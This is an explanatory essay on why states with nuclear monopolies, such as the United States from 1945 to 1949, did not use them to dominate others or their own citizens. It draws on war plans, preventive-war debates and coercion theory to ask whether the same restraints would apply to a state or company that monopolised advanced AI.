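# Why states have not used nuclear monopolies to dominate, and whether the same restraints would apply to advanced AI

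## What does it mean to say that nuclear monopolies have held?

A nuclear monopoly exists where one party has nuclear weapons and the parties it deals with have none. Several governments have been in that position since 1945, towards the whole world, a neighbour or their own citizens, and none has turned it into rule by nuclear threat. Historians and political scientists have long argued about why. The question now also matters for advanced AI (systems that match or exceed people at most cognitive work, including military and government work), which some people expect to give whoever has it first a comparable advantage. The same restraint might appear again if it came from something durable in politics or in people, but it might not if it came from the peculiar nature of the bomb.

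The word "monopoly" covers three situations. In a global monopoly, only one state has nuclear weapons. This has happened once, when the United States was the only state with the bomb from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. In one-sided possession, only one side in a dispute between states has nuclear weapons, as when Britain fought Argentina over the Falkland Islands in 1982. In a domestic monopoly, a government has nuclear weapons and nobody else inside its borders does. All nine nuclear-armed states have had a domestic monopoly since their first bomb.

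Saying that nuclear monopolies "held" describes how the states that had them behaved, not how long the monopolies lasted. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States did not use the threat of atomic attack to dictate terms to other governments, and the Soviet Union felt free to blockade West Berlin in 1948. In disputes where only one state had nuclear weapons, that state has never governed the other by threatening to bomb it. Nor has any government kept its own citizens obedient by threatening them with nuclear weapons. Even North Korea's rulers, who are as harsh as any, rely on police, informers and prison camps.

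To say that nuclear monopolies have held is to say that nobody with a monopoly has used it as a conqueror or tyrant might be expected to. That is surprising, but it does not mean that nuclear weapons have never been used to coerce. While it was the only nuclear power, the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan to compel a surrender. Governments have made nuclear threats since. Russia has taken land from Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, by ordinary force rather than nuclear threat, but it also warned outsiders about its arsenal, so the weapons were relevant. A threat may also work without anyone voicing it, in which case the record will not show it.

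### The vocabulary of threats

Coercion is getting another party to act as you wish by threatening harm. A robber who demands your money or your life is coercing you, but a pickpocket is not, because you never get to choose. Similarly, an army can take a province by occupying it, but a government that threatens to destroy a city unless it receives the province succeeds only if the other side gives in.

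Deterrence is coercion meant to stop someone from starting something, as when North Korea warns that it would answer an invasion with nuclear weapons. Compellence, a term the economist Thomas Schelling coined in the 1960s, is coercion meant to make someone change what they are doing or give something up, as when President Kennedy demanded in 1962 that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba. Rule by nuclear threat would need compellence to extract taxes, territory or obedience, and deterrence to prevent revolt.

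Neither works without credibility, which is how far the target believes that the other side would carry out its threat or promise. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, doubted in 1961 that the United States would trade New York for Paris, meaning that it would use its nuclear weapons to defend a French city even if the Soviet Union struck an American one in return.

Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with a devastating one. Britain keeps a missile submarine on patrol at all times so that it could retaliate even if an enemy destroyed every base on land. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with the researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, describes this capability as the foundation of nuclear deterrence.

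### Five explanations, and where each could apply

There are five main possible explanations for why governments have held back. Targets may not believe nuclear threats, and so refuse to give in, because carrying one out would be far out of proportion to most disputes or would do the attacker too much harm. Leaders may fear retaliation from the target or from someone acting on its behalf. People in the chain of command, from ministers down to missile crews, may refuse an order to attack, or leaders may never give the order because they expect a refusal. Rulers may need the trade and labour of the people they could destroy. Finally, leaders may think a nuclear attack would be wrong. Scholars use the term "nuclear taboo" for a shared belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong, whatever the advantage.

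The table shows where each explanation could apply at all. A "yes" means only that the explanation is not ruled out.

| Explanation | Global monopoly (1945–49) | One-sided possession | Domestic monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats are hard to believe | Yes | Yes | Yes: the ruler would be destroying his own country |
| Fear of retaliation | Not in kind; possibly by conventional armies | Not in kind by the target; possibly by a nuclear-armed ally | Not in kind |
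| People in the chain of command | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Need for trade and labour | Partly: there was little trade with the Soviet Union to lose | Yes, if the target is worth more intact | Yes: the population is the tax base |
| Moral aversion | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Fear of nuclear retaliation, unlike the other restraints, depends on the threatened side or its allies having nuclear weapons. It is probably the first reason most people would give for why nobody has fought a nuclear war, and it explains well how the United States and the Soviet Union behaved once both had large arsenals. But by then neither had a monopoly over the other. A state facing a nuclear monopoly would need an ally to retaliate in kind, and a population threatened by its own government has no such ally. A ruler who threatened his own cities might still fear a revolt or a foreign intervention, but any brutal government runs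 those risks, and they have not stopped governments from shooting protesters.

Fear of retaliation might matter more for AI than it did for nuclear monopolies, because the main rivals of a state that monopolized advanced AI would already have nuclear weapons. In their 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that if nuclear deterrence survives, fear of reprisal will continue to limit what any state can impose on its major nuclear-armed adversaries. If AI undermines deterrence, they say, the leading state could dominate. Foreign arsenals would not check a domestic monopoly over AI unless a foreign power chose to risk war over how another government treats its citizens.

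A single explanation need not cover all three columns. Restraint at home may have had different causes from restraint abroad. Several causes may also have been present at once, any of which would have been enough. That would be reassuring, because restraint would continue if one were removed, but it would make it very hard to learn from the record which of them mattered.

### Why people compare AI with the bomb

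Analysts have compared AI to more than fifty things, including electricity, the Industrial Revolution and contact with extraterrestrials. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) judges that the nuclear comparison has become the dominant one. She cites a US congressional commission on China, which in 2024 recommended that the US race to advanced AI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". People who want to restrain AI also draw on nuclear history. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI among those who have looked to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects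 nuclear facilities, as a model for regulating AI.

Most of these comparisons concern how to build the technology or how to control its spread. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also includes the years of American nuclear monopoly among the episodes that experts and officials consult for lessons about artificial superintelligence, an AI that would surpass people in every cognitive field. But a more informal argument, common in online discussion of AI governance, is directly about power.

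The argument starts from the fact that governments already hold overwhelming force. The United States, Britain and France have nuclear arsenals and professional armies that no group of citizens could resist, yet they are among the freest countries in history. Their politicians do not use the army to seize wealth, and they spend most tax revenue on pensions, health care, schools and benefits. So concentrated force is not enough by itself to destroy freedom, and AI in the hands of the same governments might be no worse.

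This argument correctly refutes the view that any government able to crush its citizens will do so. But it does not identify what restrains governments, and without a cause we cannot extend the argument from nuclear weapons to AI. If governments behave well because they depend on their citizens' work, advanced AI could remove that reason, as oil revenue has for some rulers. The choice of countries also makes the argument look stronger than it is. Russia, China and North Korea have the same domestic monopoly as France and are not free, so the record shows at most that the monopoly does not determine whether a country is free.

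A commenter in the discussion of *How Powerful AIs Get Cheap*, a November 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, does name a cause. The commenter concedes that a government could in principle use nuclear weapons to blackmail anyone inside its borders if enough people in the chain of command worked together, but argues that the chain is too wide and complex for any one person to easily turn the weapons to private ends. On this account, the state has enough power to stop others from acquiring the bomb but has trouble using that power for extortion. The commenter would apply the same design to AI by making the government hard to seize from within and spreading control over one superintelligence project among many people, instead of creating more superintelligences.

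This argument is more useful because it can be checked. But in the United States the president alone has the authority to order a nuclear launch and, as Gibbons describes, can do so from anywhere on Earth. The many people who carry out the order restrain the president only if they would refuse it. The forum reply gives no evidence that they would, and a force run by AI might have far fewer such people.

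It matters whether the record of restraint is a good guide, because the nuclear comparison tends to push people towards giving governments control of AI. During the dispute between the AI developer Anthropic and the US Department of War, the technology writer Ben Thompson took up a comparison between AI and nuclear weapons that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had drawn. As Robert Wiblin summarises Thompson's reasoning, if AI is really that powerful, a company that builds it is creating a power base that could rival the US military. Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* starts from the principle that the nation-state must have a monopoly on the use of force. The forum reply likewise holds that if anyone but the state has the final say over a superintelligence, the state is no longer in charge. These arguments for a domestic monopoly over AI are much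 easier to accept if you believe that the domestic monopoly over the bomb has been safe for reasons that will also apply to AI.

### The case against the analogy

Gibbons thinks the analogy is leading AI policy in the wrong direction. She writes that others have weighed its general merits, but that three parts of it need more scrutiny: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing. She wants a policy that gives the US government space and time to deal with the many threats that advanced AI may pose, which is hard to reconcile with the commission's language of "racing to and acquiring" it.

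She accepts half of the comparison on command and control. The head of each leading AI company, like the president, is one person whose decisions could eventually harm millions. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first. In polls, most Americans say they are uncomfortable with sole authority, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to decide. She sees similar unease about power over AI and finds the analogy helpful on this point.

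Gibbons argues that the comparison fails because the harm comes about differently. A president who orders a launch kills people directly, within about half an hour, while a chief executive who releases an AI model causes harm only indirectly, when other people use it to develop biological weapons, attack infrastructure, manipulate markets or spread false information. She quotes two experts who say the nuclear world has "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a general capability.

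This is a strong objection to treating AI policy as nuclear policy. It has less force against the informal argument about concentrated power, which concerns what the owner of a capability does with it, not what the public does. A government that kept its most capable system to itself would resemble a nuclear-armed state more than a company with a product to release. LaRoche and Panda (2026) also doubt the comparison in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, but they argue that for AI, as for nuclear weapons, governing the technology at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

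AI is a general-purpose technology, which is why AI Frontiers calls a policy built on the nuclear analogy conceptually flawed. This difference does affect how the owner might behave. A government can use a nuclear weapon to destroy things or threaten to. It could use advanced AI to watch people, persuade them, run its offices or command its police, and much of that would look like ordinary administration. Everyone would know if a government broke eighty years of nuclear restraint, but it might be difficult to tell when a government had stopped restraining its use of AI, or whether it had ever done so.

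It is also unclear whether a monopoly over AI could last. *How Powerful AIs Get Cheap* compares AI to cryptography rather than nuclear weapons, because cryptography is expensive to design but trivial to copy. The US government kept a near-monopoly on encryption for more than thirty years, while the work required machines that few others could afford. In 1943, the Navy paid $50,000 for each of its codebreaking machines, or about $1 million today. Then academic researchers rediscovered the secret methods in the late 1970s, personal computers became powerful enough to run them, and official control had collapsed by about 2000. The essay predicts that AI will go the same way as training costs fall and people steal or leak models. However, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) pointed out that a large language model, like a nuclear explosion, requires finite physical inputs, which a government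 can try to control.

The two positions differ less than they seem to. Even *How Powerful AIs Get Cheap* expects whoever has the most computing hardware to hold a temporary natural monopoly on the first strategically important models. That would resemble the position of the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it had a weapon no rival could yet match and good reason to think the advantage would not last.

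## Why did the United States not dictate terms while only it had the bomb?

The American monopoly was much weaker than it sounds. The US Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) lists 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*, an unofficial count by an American environmental group, gives higher figures for the same years: 6, 11, 32, 110 and 235. On either count, the United States had a few dozen bombs or fewer for most of its monopoly. On the official figures, the 170 bombs of 1949 together had less than half the explosive power of the first hydrogen bomb, which the United States tested in 1952.

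President Truman did not know how few atomic bombs the United States had until 1947. Someone in the room recalled that he "looked grim and gray" at the news. According to *The Sandia Pioneers* (American Diplomacy, 2002), the armed forces lacked the parts for the roughly 400 bombs they thought they would need to defeat the Soviet Union, and they lacked the teams to assemble the few they had.

Delivering a bomb was harder still. The political scientist Paul Avey counts only thirty to thirty-five aircraft able to carry an atomic bomb from 1946 to mid-1948 in *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, his study of how Soviet leaders behaved under the monopoly. All were in one unit at Roswell, New Mexico, and they could reach Soviet targets only from bases abroad. In 1948 a crew of thirty-nine needed nearly two days to assemble one weapon, and all the crews together could ready two a day. General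 Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command, the long-range bomber force, late that year and ordered a simulated attack. On half of the 303 bombing runs, the crews missed by more than 10,100 feet, too far for a Hiroshima-sized bomb to destroy the target.

### What the war planners wanted

In September 1945, two weeks after Japan's formal surrender, the Army Air Forces produced a first estimate of how many atomic bombs the country needed. The planners assumed a war with the Soviet Union and listed 66 cities as targets. They estimated that 39 bombs would destroy the 15 most important cities and 204 would destroy all 66. They added 20 bombs to each figure, ten for enemy bases in the Western Hemisphere and ten for choke points such as the Suez Canal, which brought the totals to 59 and 224. They expected 35 per cent of the bombers to be lost and a quarter of the remaining bombs to miss, so only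 about 48 per cent of the bombs would hit their targets. Dividing the totals by 0.48 gave a minimum stock of 123 bombs and an ideal stock of 466.

The planners sent the study to General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project. Groves (1945), in *Atomic Bomb Production*, replied that the numbers were excessive. He thought that each bomb would destroy at least twice the area the planners had assumed, and that bombers need not flatten a city to put it out of action. "Hiroshima no longer exists as a city," he wrote, although much of it had escaped total destruction. But the planners were far too optimistic about accuracy. They had assumed that three-quarters of the bombs would land within 3,500 feet of the target, and three years later LeMay's crews still could not come near that accuracy.

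The plans that followed grew with the stockpile and usually ran ahead of it. Battle (2026), in *Atomic Cowboys*, traces them through the 1940s.

| Plan | Bombs | Soviet cities | Official stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air force estimate, September 1945 | 123 to 466 | 15 to 66 | 2 |
| Broiler, 1947 | 34 | 24 | 13 |
| Trojan, January 1949 | 147 | 70 | 50 in 1948, 170 in 1949 |
| Offtackle, 1949 | 220 in the first stage | 104 | 170 |

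During 1949 the stockpile grew large enough for Trojan. A committee under the air force general Hubert Harmon assessed the likely effects of an attack on the 70 cities. The *Harmon Report* (1949) estimated that it would kill up to 2.7 million of the 28 million people living there and cause another 4 million casualties. According to Gentile's *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (2000), the committee expected the bombing to destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender. It thought the attack might even confirm what Soviet propaganda said about America, unite the population and "increase their will to fight".

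The American military's own Harmon committee thought an atomic offensive was the only way to do serious damage quickly once a war had begun. But it also estimated that carrying out the offensive in full would leave the Soviet government in power and still fighting. This undermines the idea that the United States could have dictated terms, because a state that wants obedience has to threaten something worse than obeying.

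Offtackle, the larger plan that replaced Trojan, did not solve this problem and added others. Battle reports that a Pentagon evaluation group examined the plan in early 1950 and found that Strategic Air Command could support only a third of the flights the plan required. The group also expected Soviet defences to shoot down half the bombers in a daylight raid, or a third at night. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, adopted the plan anyway.

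### An army as a counter-threat

The Soviet Union could not hit American cities, but its army could conquer much of Western Europe. Avey puts the Red Army at about 175 divisions, which could grow to 320 within thirty days of mobilisation. In March 1949 the British thought that the Western powers could muster ten divisions and some brigades. According to a policy paper that Truman approved in November 1948, Soviet forces could overrun continental Europe, and the Near East as far as Cairo, in about six months, or in two months according to some other analyses.

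American planners more or less accepted this. They assumed that in a war their troops would first retreat from the continent to Britain and the Suez area. Bombers would then wear down Soviet industry while the United States raised an army to fight its way back. The war would have resembled the Second World War, with atomic bombs replacing mass conventional bombing. Avey concedes that some intelligence exaggerated Soviet strength, but not by enough to change the overall assessment.

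Only the United States had the bomb, but the Soviet army could still do terrible harm in Western Europe, which was in effect a hostage. American officials feared that if the Soviet Union captured Europe's factories, it could eventually defeat the United States itself. The United States therefore had to fear retaliation even while it had a nuclear monopoly.

### An offer to give up the monopoly

The largest proposal the United States made about the bomb in these years was to give it up, on conditions. In December 1945 the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed on a United Nations commission for atomic energy that would answer to the Security Council, where each permanent member has a veto. In June 1946 the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed a much stricter system. American Foreign Relations describes a plan in which an international authority would punish, possibly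 by atomic attack, any state that broke a promise not to build atomic weapons, and no veto could protect the offender. The United States would dispose of its own bombs once the controls were working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which every state would destroy its atomic weapons within three months, without inspections. Truman would not "throw away our gun" until he was sure that nobody else could arm. Each government wanted the other to go first. Stalin, who had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, had good reason to dislike the American version. He would have had to stop the programme and let inspectors in while the United States still had its weapons, and the Americans would have known how to make more even after giving them up.

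The Baruch Plan was the closest Truman's government came to using its nuclear monopoly to set terms for the post-war world, but the plan included no ultimatum. When the Soviet Union rejected it, the United States kept its bombs and went on arguing at the United Nations.

### The argument for striking first

From 1945, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell urged the Western powers to form an alliance that would grow into a world government, and to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it joined or at least accepted international control of atomic energy. People have argued ever since about whether he was advocating preventive war, a war started now because the enemy will be stronger later.

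Whether Bertrand Russell was advocating war against the Soviet Union depends on what he expected to happen. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes calling for war outright from calling for war unless the other side gives in. Someone who makes the second call may think the other side will probably give in, or that it probably won't. Perkins goes through more than a dozen of Russell's public statements and finds no outright call for war. From 1945 to 1947, Russell wanted to threaten war and thought the threat would work. "I am inclined to think that Russia would acquiesce," he said in December 1947. By May 1948, after the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia, he told a correspondent, Walter Marseille, that he no longer thought the Russians would yield without war, but he still wanted to issue the threat.

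Douglas Lackey, another Russell scholar, argues that the distinction hardly matters, because a great power will refuse any ultimatum that requires it to give up its sovereignty. Perkins replies that Russell was asking the Soviet Union to give up only the right to arm and make war, and would have let it remain socialist. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?* also defends him, arguing that he meant the threat to prevent a war. It contrasts him with Albert Einstein, who wanted to invite the Russians into a world government and, if they declined, to form it without them but let them join later.

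Perkins is probably right about what Russell hoped for. But in October 1945 Russell wrote that if the Soviet Union refused, "a casus belli would not be difficult to find", which suggests he was ready to go through with it. Either way, his example shows that an intelligent observer could see the option of dictating terms and argue for it in public while the monopoly lasted.

The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped to design the plutonium bomb, favoured an early attack on the Soviet Union. According to a magazine obituary, he asked people who wanted to bomb the Russians tomorrow why they should not do it today. The remark dates from about 1950 and is known only second-hand.

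Preventive war had serious supporters in the armed forces, most of them discreet. According to Gentile, a secret memorandum by Admiral Ralph Ofstie in April 1948 strongly advocated a preventive war fought largely with atomic weapons. A board that evaluated the 1946 bomb tests at Bikini had used more official channels in December 1947 to recommend that the United States rethink what counts as aggression, so that it could strike an enemy who was preparing an atomic attack. The Joint Chiefs sent the report to Truman with those paragraphs bracketed for his attention. They told him that so large a change was a political decision, and did not try to talk him out of it.

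The most notorious appeals for preventive war came in 1950, a year after the Soviet Union got the bomb. In August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the country should be willing to do whatever peace required, including "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the air force chief of staff removed him from his post. The end of the monopoly seems to have made advocates of preventive war more outspoken.

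Accounts differ on how close any of this came to being policy. Perkins writes that the Pentagon's secret plans, including Broiler and Trojan, featured surprise nuclear attacks on the Soviet Union. That is hard to reconcile with Avey's account, in which the plans begin with an American retreat across Europe. Gentile, who is critical of the planners, says that preventive war never became official policy. But he thinks they were planning to win a war, and that the idea of deterring one came mostly after 1950.

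Truman gave his own reason in his memoirs: "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns that Truman was looking back from a time when deterrence had become the accepted doctrine. NSC-68, the policy review that the State Department official Paul Nitze wrote in early 1950, is a better guide because it was written while the question was still open. It says that an atomic attack would be a powerful blow but would probably not make the Kremlin give in, and that Soviet forces could still take most of Europe and Asia. It adds that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant and would doubt that the war was just, and that a victory won this way would make it harder to build a tolerable world afterwards. The practical objection is essentially the same as the Harmon committee's, but Nitze plainly thought that the separate moral objection mattered too.

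### What the bomb did to Soviet behaviour

Some American diplomats tried, clumsily, to use the monopoly as leverage. At a reception in London in September 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket unless Molotov stopped stalling. Molotov responded with jokes about the bomb. Avey reports that Molotov deliberately took a hard line at that meeting to avoid looking frightened.

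Early in 1946, the Yale political scientist Arnold Wolfers judged in *The Atomic Bomb and Soviet-American Relations* that the bomb had won the United States nothing from the Russians and may have impeded its diplomacy. He reasoned that the two governments were quarrelling over matters the American public thought secondary, such as democracy in Eastern Europe. Soviet leaders knew the United States would not drop atomic bombs over these matters, and in his view the mere suspicion of a threat made them less willing to give way.

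The Berlin blockade at first seems to prove him right. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the road, rail and river routes to the western sectors of Berlin, which lay deep inside its occupation zone. It wanted to stop the Western powers from creating a West German state, and it challenged the world's only nuclear power instead of waiting for its own bomb.

Avey notes that the Soviet Union carried out the Berlin blockade cautiously. Soviet officials had spent months testing American reactions by harassing trains, and they made no preparations for a wider war. When the Western powers began supplying the city by air, Soviet forces did not shoot down the aircraft or jam the radar, and Soviet officers kept working with Western ones to manage the air routes. They also let food and coal into the western sectors from their own zone. An American intelligence office judged in October 1948 that this trade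 still met most of those sectors' needs. In May 1949, with the airlift succeeding and a West German state being formed, Stalin ended the blockade in return for almost nothing.

There is good evidence that the bomb worried Stalin. After Hiroshima, he told his scientists that the balance had been broken. Six days into the Berlin blockade, before any American bombers had arrived in Britain, the Soviet leadership approved new anti-aircraft forces, mainly to defend Moscow. But Avey admits he has little direct evidence that anyone in the Kremlin weighed the American arsenal when deciding what to do about Berlin. He infers that they did from what Soviet leaders said about the bomb at other times and from how well their conduct fits that explanation. Stalin was cautious and his country had just lost tens of millions of people, so he might have avoided a war with the United States even if it had not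 had the bomb.

Winston Churchill claimed far more for the bomb, saying in 1949 that without it Europe would already have been communist and London under bombardment. White (1954) quotes him approvingly in *The Current Concept of American Military Strength*. Nobody can test Churchill's claim, and Avey notes that few senior American officials at the time expected the Soviet Union to start a war on purpose.

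The historian David Holloway, whom Avey cites, concludes that the monopoly probably made the Soviet Union more careful about using force, because it feared a war, but also less willing to compromise, because it feared looking weak. If so, Wolfers and Avey are both right. The bomb gave the United States some power to deter the Soviet Union but very little to compel it. Stalin kept the countries he already held, but he backed away from new gains in northern Japan in 1945 and in Iran and Turkey in 1946, and the bomb was only one of his reasons for doing so.

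The United States made little attempt to dictate terms. Its one real nuclear gesture during the Berlin crisis was to announce in July 1948 that it was sending sixty B-29 bombers to Britain. According to Avey, none of them could carry an atomic bomb, and the Soviet leadership probably knew this.

### Weighing the explanations

The shortage of bombs only partly explains why the United States did not dictate terms. Even a small arsenal could have posed a serious threat. Gromyko later recalled that the Soviet General Staff feared what the Americans might do with ten or fifteen bombs, and Stalin said in 1950 that a few could destroy Moscow. The shortage was also partly a choice. The reactor that made plutonium had real technical problems, but Truman also held the defence budget to about $15 billion a year, and according to *American Foreign Relations* the army lost more than three-quarters of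 its men within nine months. A government bent on domination would surely have put bomb production first. The stockpile could grow quickly, as it did between 1947 and 1949, when it increased thirteenfold.

War-weariness helps to explain the low military budget and the lack of a large army. It does less to explain why nobody issued a threat, because a threat that works requires no fighting. It also had limits, since the same public accepted the Berlin airlift, which risked war, and then a war in Korea in 1950.

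The lack of an achievable objective was a harder problem to solve. More bombs would not have helped much, because even after a successful atomic offensive, someone would still have had to invade and occupy the Soviet Union, and the Red Army would by then have occupied Western Europe. It is also hard to name a worthwhile demand that Stalin would have granted rather than face an atomic attack. He saw control of Eastern Europe as protection against the next German invasion.

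*Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's internal think tank, ranks moral aversion to starting a war as probably the most important of several reasons why the United States did not exploit its monopoly. The removal of Anderson and the language of NSC-68 support this. But American leaders had much less objection to killing civilians with atomic bombs once someone else had started a war. According to Gentile, the planners of Broiler regarded the suffering of Soviet civilians as a bonus, and in 1948 Truman told his defence secretary that he prayed he would never have to use the bomb again but would do so if necessary. The broader taboo against using nuclear weapons developed mostly afterwards.

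We also cannot know how far this aversion alone would have restrained Truman. Throughout the monopoly, conscience and military advice both favored restraint, so he never had to turn down an easy victory on moral grounds. We can therefore learn little from this case about what a government would do if it expected its monopoly to bring quick and easy submission, as some people expect of advanced AI.

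A last explanation is that American leaders thought they had plenty of time. American Foreign Relations says that the Soviet test came fifteen years earlier than Washington had expected. That may be true of some officials but not all, since the army's head of plans warned in January 1947 that the Soviet Union would have atomic weapons within a few years, and the policy paper of November 1948 forecast a full Soviet nuclear capability by 1955. Complacency may have limited support for preventive war, because anyone who expected the monopoly to last until the 1960s had no reason to hurry. Those who expected it to end soon disagreed about how to respond. Wolfers thought little could be done with the monopoly, while Russell wanted the West to act quickly. On 3 September 1949, five days after the Soviet test but before the West had found out about it, Russell published an article urging the West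 to use its temporary advantage, even to the point of war, before the Russians had a bomb.

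## Why is a nuclear threat against a weaker state hard to believe?

Stalin could have answered an American atomic attack by sending his army into Western Europe. Most states that have faced a nuclear power on their own have had no comparable way to retaliate. When Britain demanded in 1982 that Argentina withdraw its troops from the Falkland Islands, Argentina had no nuclear weapons, no nuclear-armed ally and no way of hurting Britain at home. It refused anyway, and Britain had to retake the islands with ships and infantry.

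A simple rule shows why this is puzzling. Suppose a government receives a demand backed by a nuclear threat. Let p be its estimate of the probability that the other side will attack if it refuses, D the damage it would suffer, and V the value of what it is asked to give up. If nothing else matters, it should give in when

p × D > V

If D is 1,000 and V is 10, the target does better by giving in whenever p is above 1 per cent, even if it is 98 per cent sure that the other side is bluffing. A larger arsenal lowers this threshold. If D is 10,000, p only has to be above 0.1 per cent.

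Many people have reasoned roughly this way. *Roundtable XI-15* (Trager, Beardsley and colleagues, 2020), an exchange among political scientists about nuclear blackmail, gives several examples. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan for atomic control in 1946, thought that America could get what it wanted "if she insists on it". Fifty years later, the political scientist Robert Pape wrote that the prospect of nuclear damage would probably coerce all but the most resolute defenders.

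A sceptic must therefore show either that nuclear threats are so hard to believe that p is below V/D, which is one in a hundred in the example, or that the weaker state would lose more than V by giving in.

A state that gives in to a nuclear threat often loses more than the first demand would take, because the challenger learns that the threat works and can make further demands. Hitler said in September 1938 that the Sudetenland was his last territorial demand in Europe, and he occupied Prague within six months. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the challenger will carry out its threat, so that the target's average loss from refusing is 20, while its loss from meeting one demand is 10. If the target expects three demands of the same size, it will lose 30 by giving in to them all, so it should refuse the first. This assumes that a refusal settles the matter. If the challenger can renew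 the threat after every refusal, the target runs the 2 per cent risk again each time.

The target also needs to believe that giving in will keep it safe. Pauly and McDermott, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), note that a target must expect both punishment for defiance and a reward for submission. If the target puts the chance of attack at 3 per cent when it refuses and 2.5 per cent when it complies, complying lowers the risk by only half a percentage point. With an attack counted as a loss of 1,000, that reduction is worth 5, which is less than the 10 the target would have to give up.

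V may also be much larger for a government than for its country. Argentina's military rulers had staked their authority on the Falklands, and the general in charge lost power within days of the defeat. If keeping the islands was worth 100 to them, p would have had to exceed 10 per cent.

### Why the attacker would lose by attacking

The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann make the fullest case that the probability of a nuclear threat being carried out is tiny. *Nuclear Coercion and Nuclear Skepticism* (2017) points out that carrying out a threat can harm the threatener as well as the victim. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), the text of a 1959 lecture by the strategist Daniel Ellsberg, describes the problem as a game. The victim chooses whether to resist or comply, and the threatener chooses whether to punish or accept the result. Once the victim has resisted,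 the threat has already failed and punishing will usually just add to the threatener's losses, which the victim can work out in advance.

Any threat, including one of ordinary invasion, is harder to believe when carrying it out would hurt the state making it. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) argue that compellence is more likely to work if the challenger can credibly threaten to seize the disputed item and would suffer little harm from carrying out the threat. They think nuclear weapons meet neither condition.

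Disputes between states are often about a piece of land, a canal or a group of hostages. An army can take these things, so the target gains little by holding out. Suppose an invader has a 90 per cent chance of capturing something worth 10. A target that refuses keeps 1 on average, so it should give in if it expects to lose more than that in the fighting. A nuclear arsenal rarely makes capture more likely, so refusing a nuclear threat alone still protects the whole 10.

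Nuclear weapons can destroy opposing troops, but they may also destroy whatever the dispute was about. Sechser and Fuhrmann, in a post for the politics blog Duck of Minerva, give the example of Kashmir, which Pakistan wants from India. A Pakistani nuclear attack on Indian forces there would kill people who share the Pakistanis' religion and ethnicity, and it could leave parts of the land uninhabitable. In other disputes, nuclear weapons would add little. *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book, considers Britain's attempt to make Egypt reopen the Suez Canal in 1956. Britain might have used nuclear weapons on Egyptian troops near the canal, but its conventional forces were already adequate for attacking them. When the United States demanded in 2001 that Afghanistan hand over Osama bin Laden, nuclear weapons would not have helped to find him.

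A nuclear-armed state can still threaten to hurt the target until it gives in. In the Kashmir case, Pakistan would have to say something like "Give us Kashmir or we will attack New Delhi." But Sechser and Fuhrmann expect such an attack to bring economic sanctions, diplomatic isolation and perhaps military intervention against the attacker. Its neighbours might build their own nuclear weapons, and other states might ally against it. Costlow (2024), in *Tailoring Deterrence by Studying Restraints at the Nuclear Brink*, adds that a leader may worry that needing a nuclear weapon against a state without any would look weak, especially if the attack might not achieve its aim.

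Nobody can check how large these costs would be, because no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Sechser and Fuhrmann admit this, but they note that Britain and France faced an international uproar over Suez even though they used only conventional force. A threat's credibility depends on what the government making it and the government facing it expect, and both would probably expect a severe reaction.

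A state might accept even severe harm to save itself, but a state that makes a compellent threat is nearly always demanding something it has been living without. Pakistan, for example, has wanted all of Kashmir for decades and has survived without it. *Standoffs* lists the compellent threats by nuclear-armed states that failed between 1945 and 2001, and in none of them was the survival of the threatening state, or even its government, at stake. By contrast, a state that threatens to retaliate against an invader may be defending its existence, so its threat can be believable even if it could not credibly use the same arsenal to extort concessions.

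Suppose the disputed item is worth 10 units to the challenger and the backlash from a nuclear attack would do it 200 units of harm. The attack would not deliver the item. The challenger would gain only a reputation for carrying out its threats, so attacking would be worthwhile only if that reputation were worth more than 200 units.

This is a good argument that a calm leader would not attack, but it gives less support to the claim that p is below 1 per cent, since leaders are sometimes furious, misinformed or reckless, and the target has to allow for that. Sechser and Fuhrmann say that nuclear use is so unlikely in most disputes that challengers often rule it out and leaders rarely mention it. A target that sees this may treat p as zero, which is natural but does not quite follow the rule when D is enormous. The sceptics' case is stronger if the target also expects more demands to follow.

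### A threat that leaves something to chance

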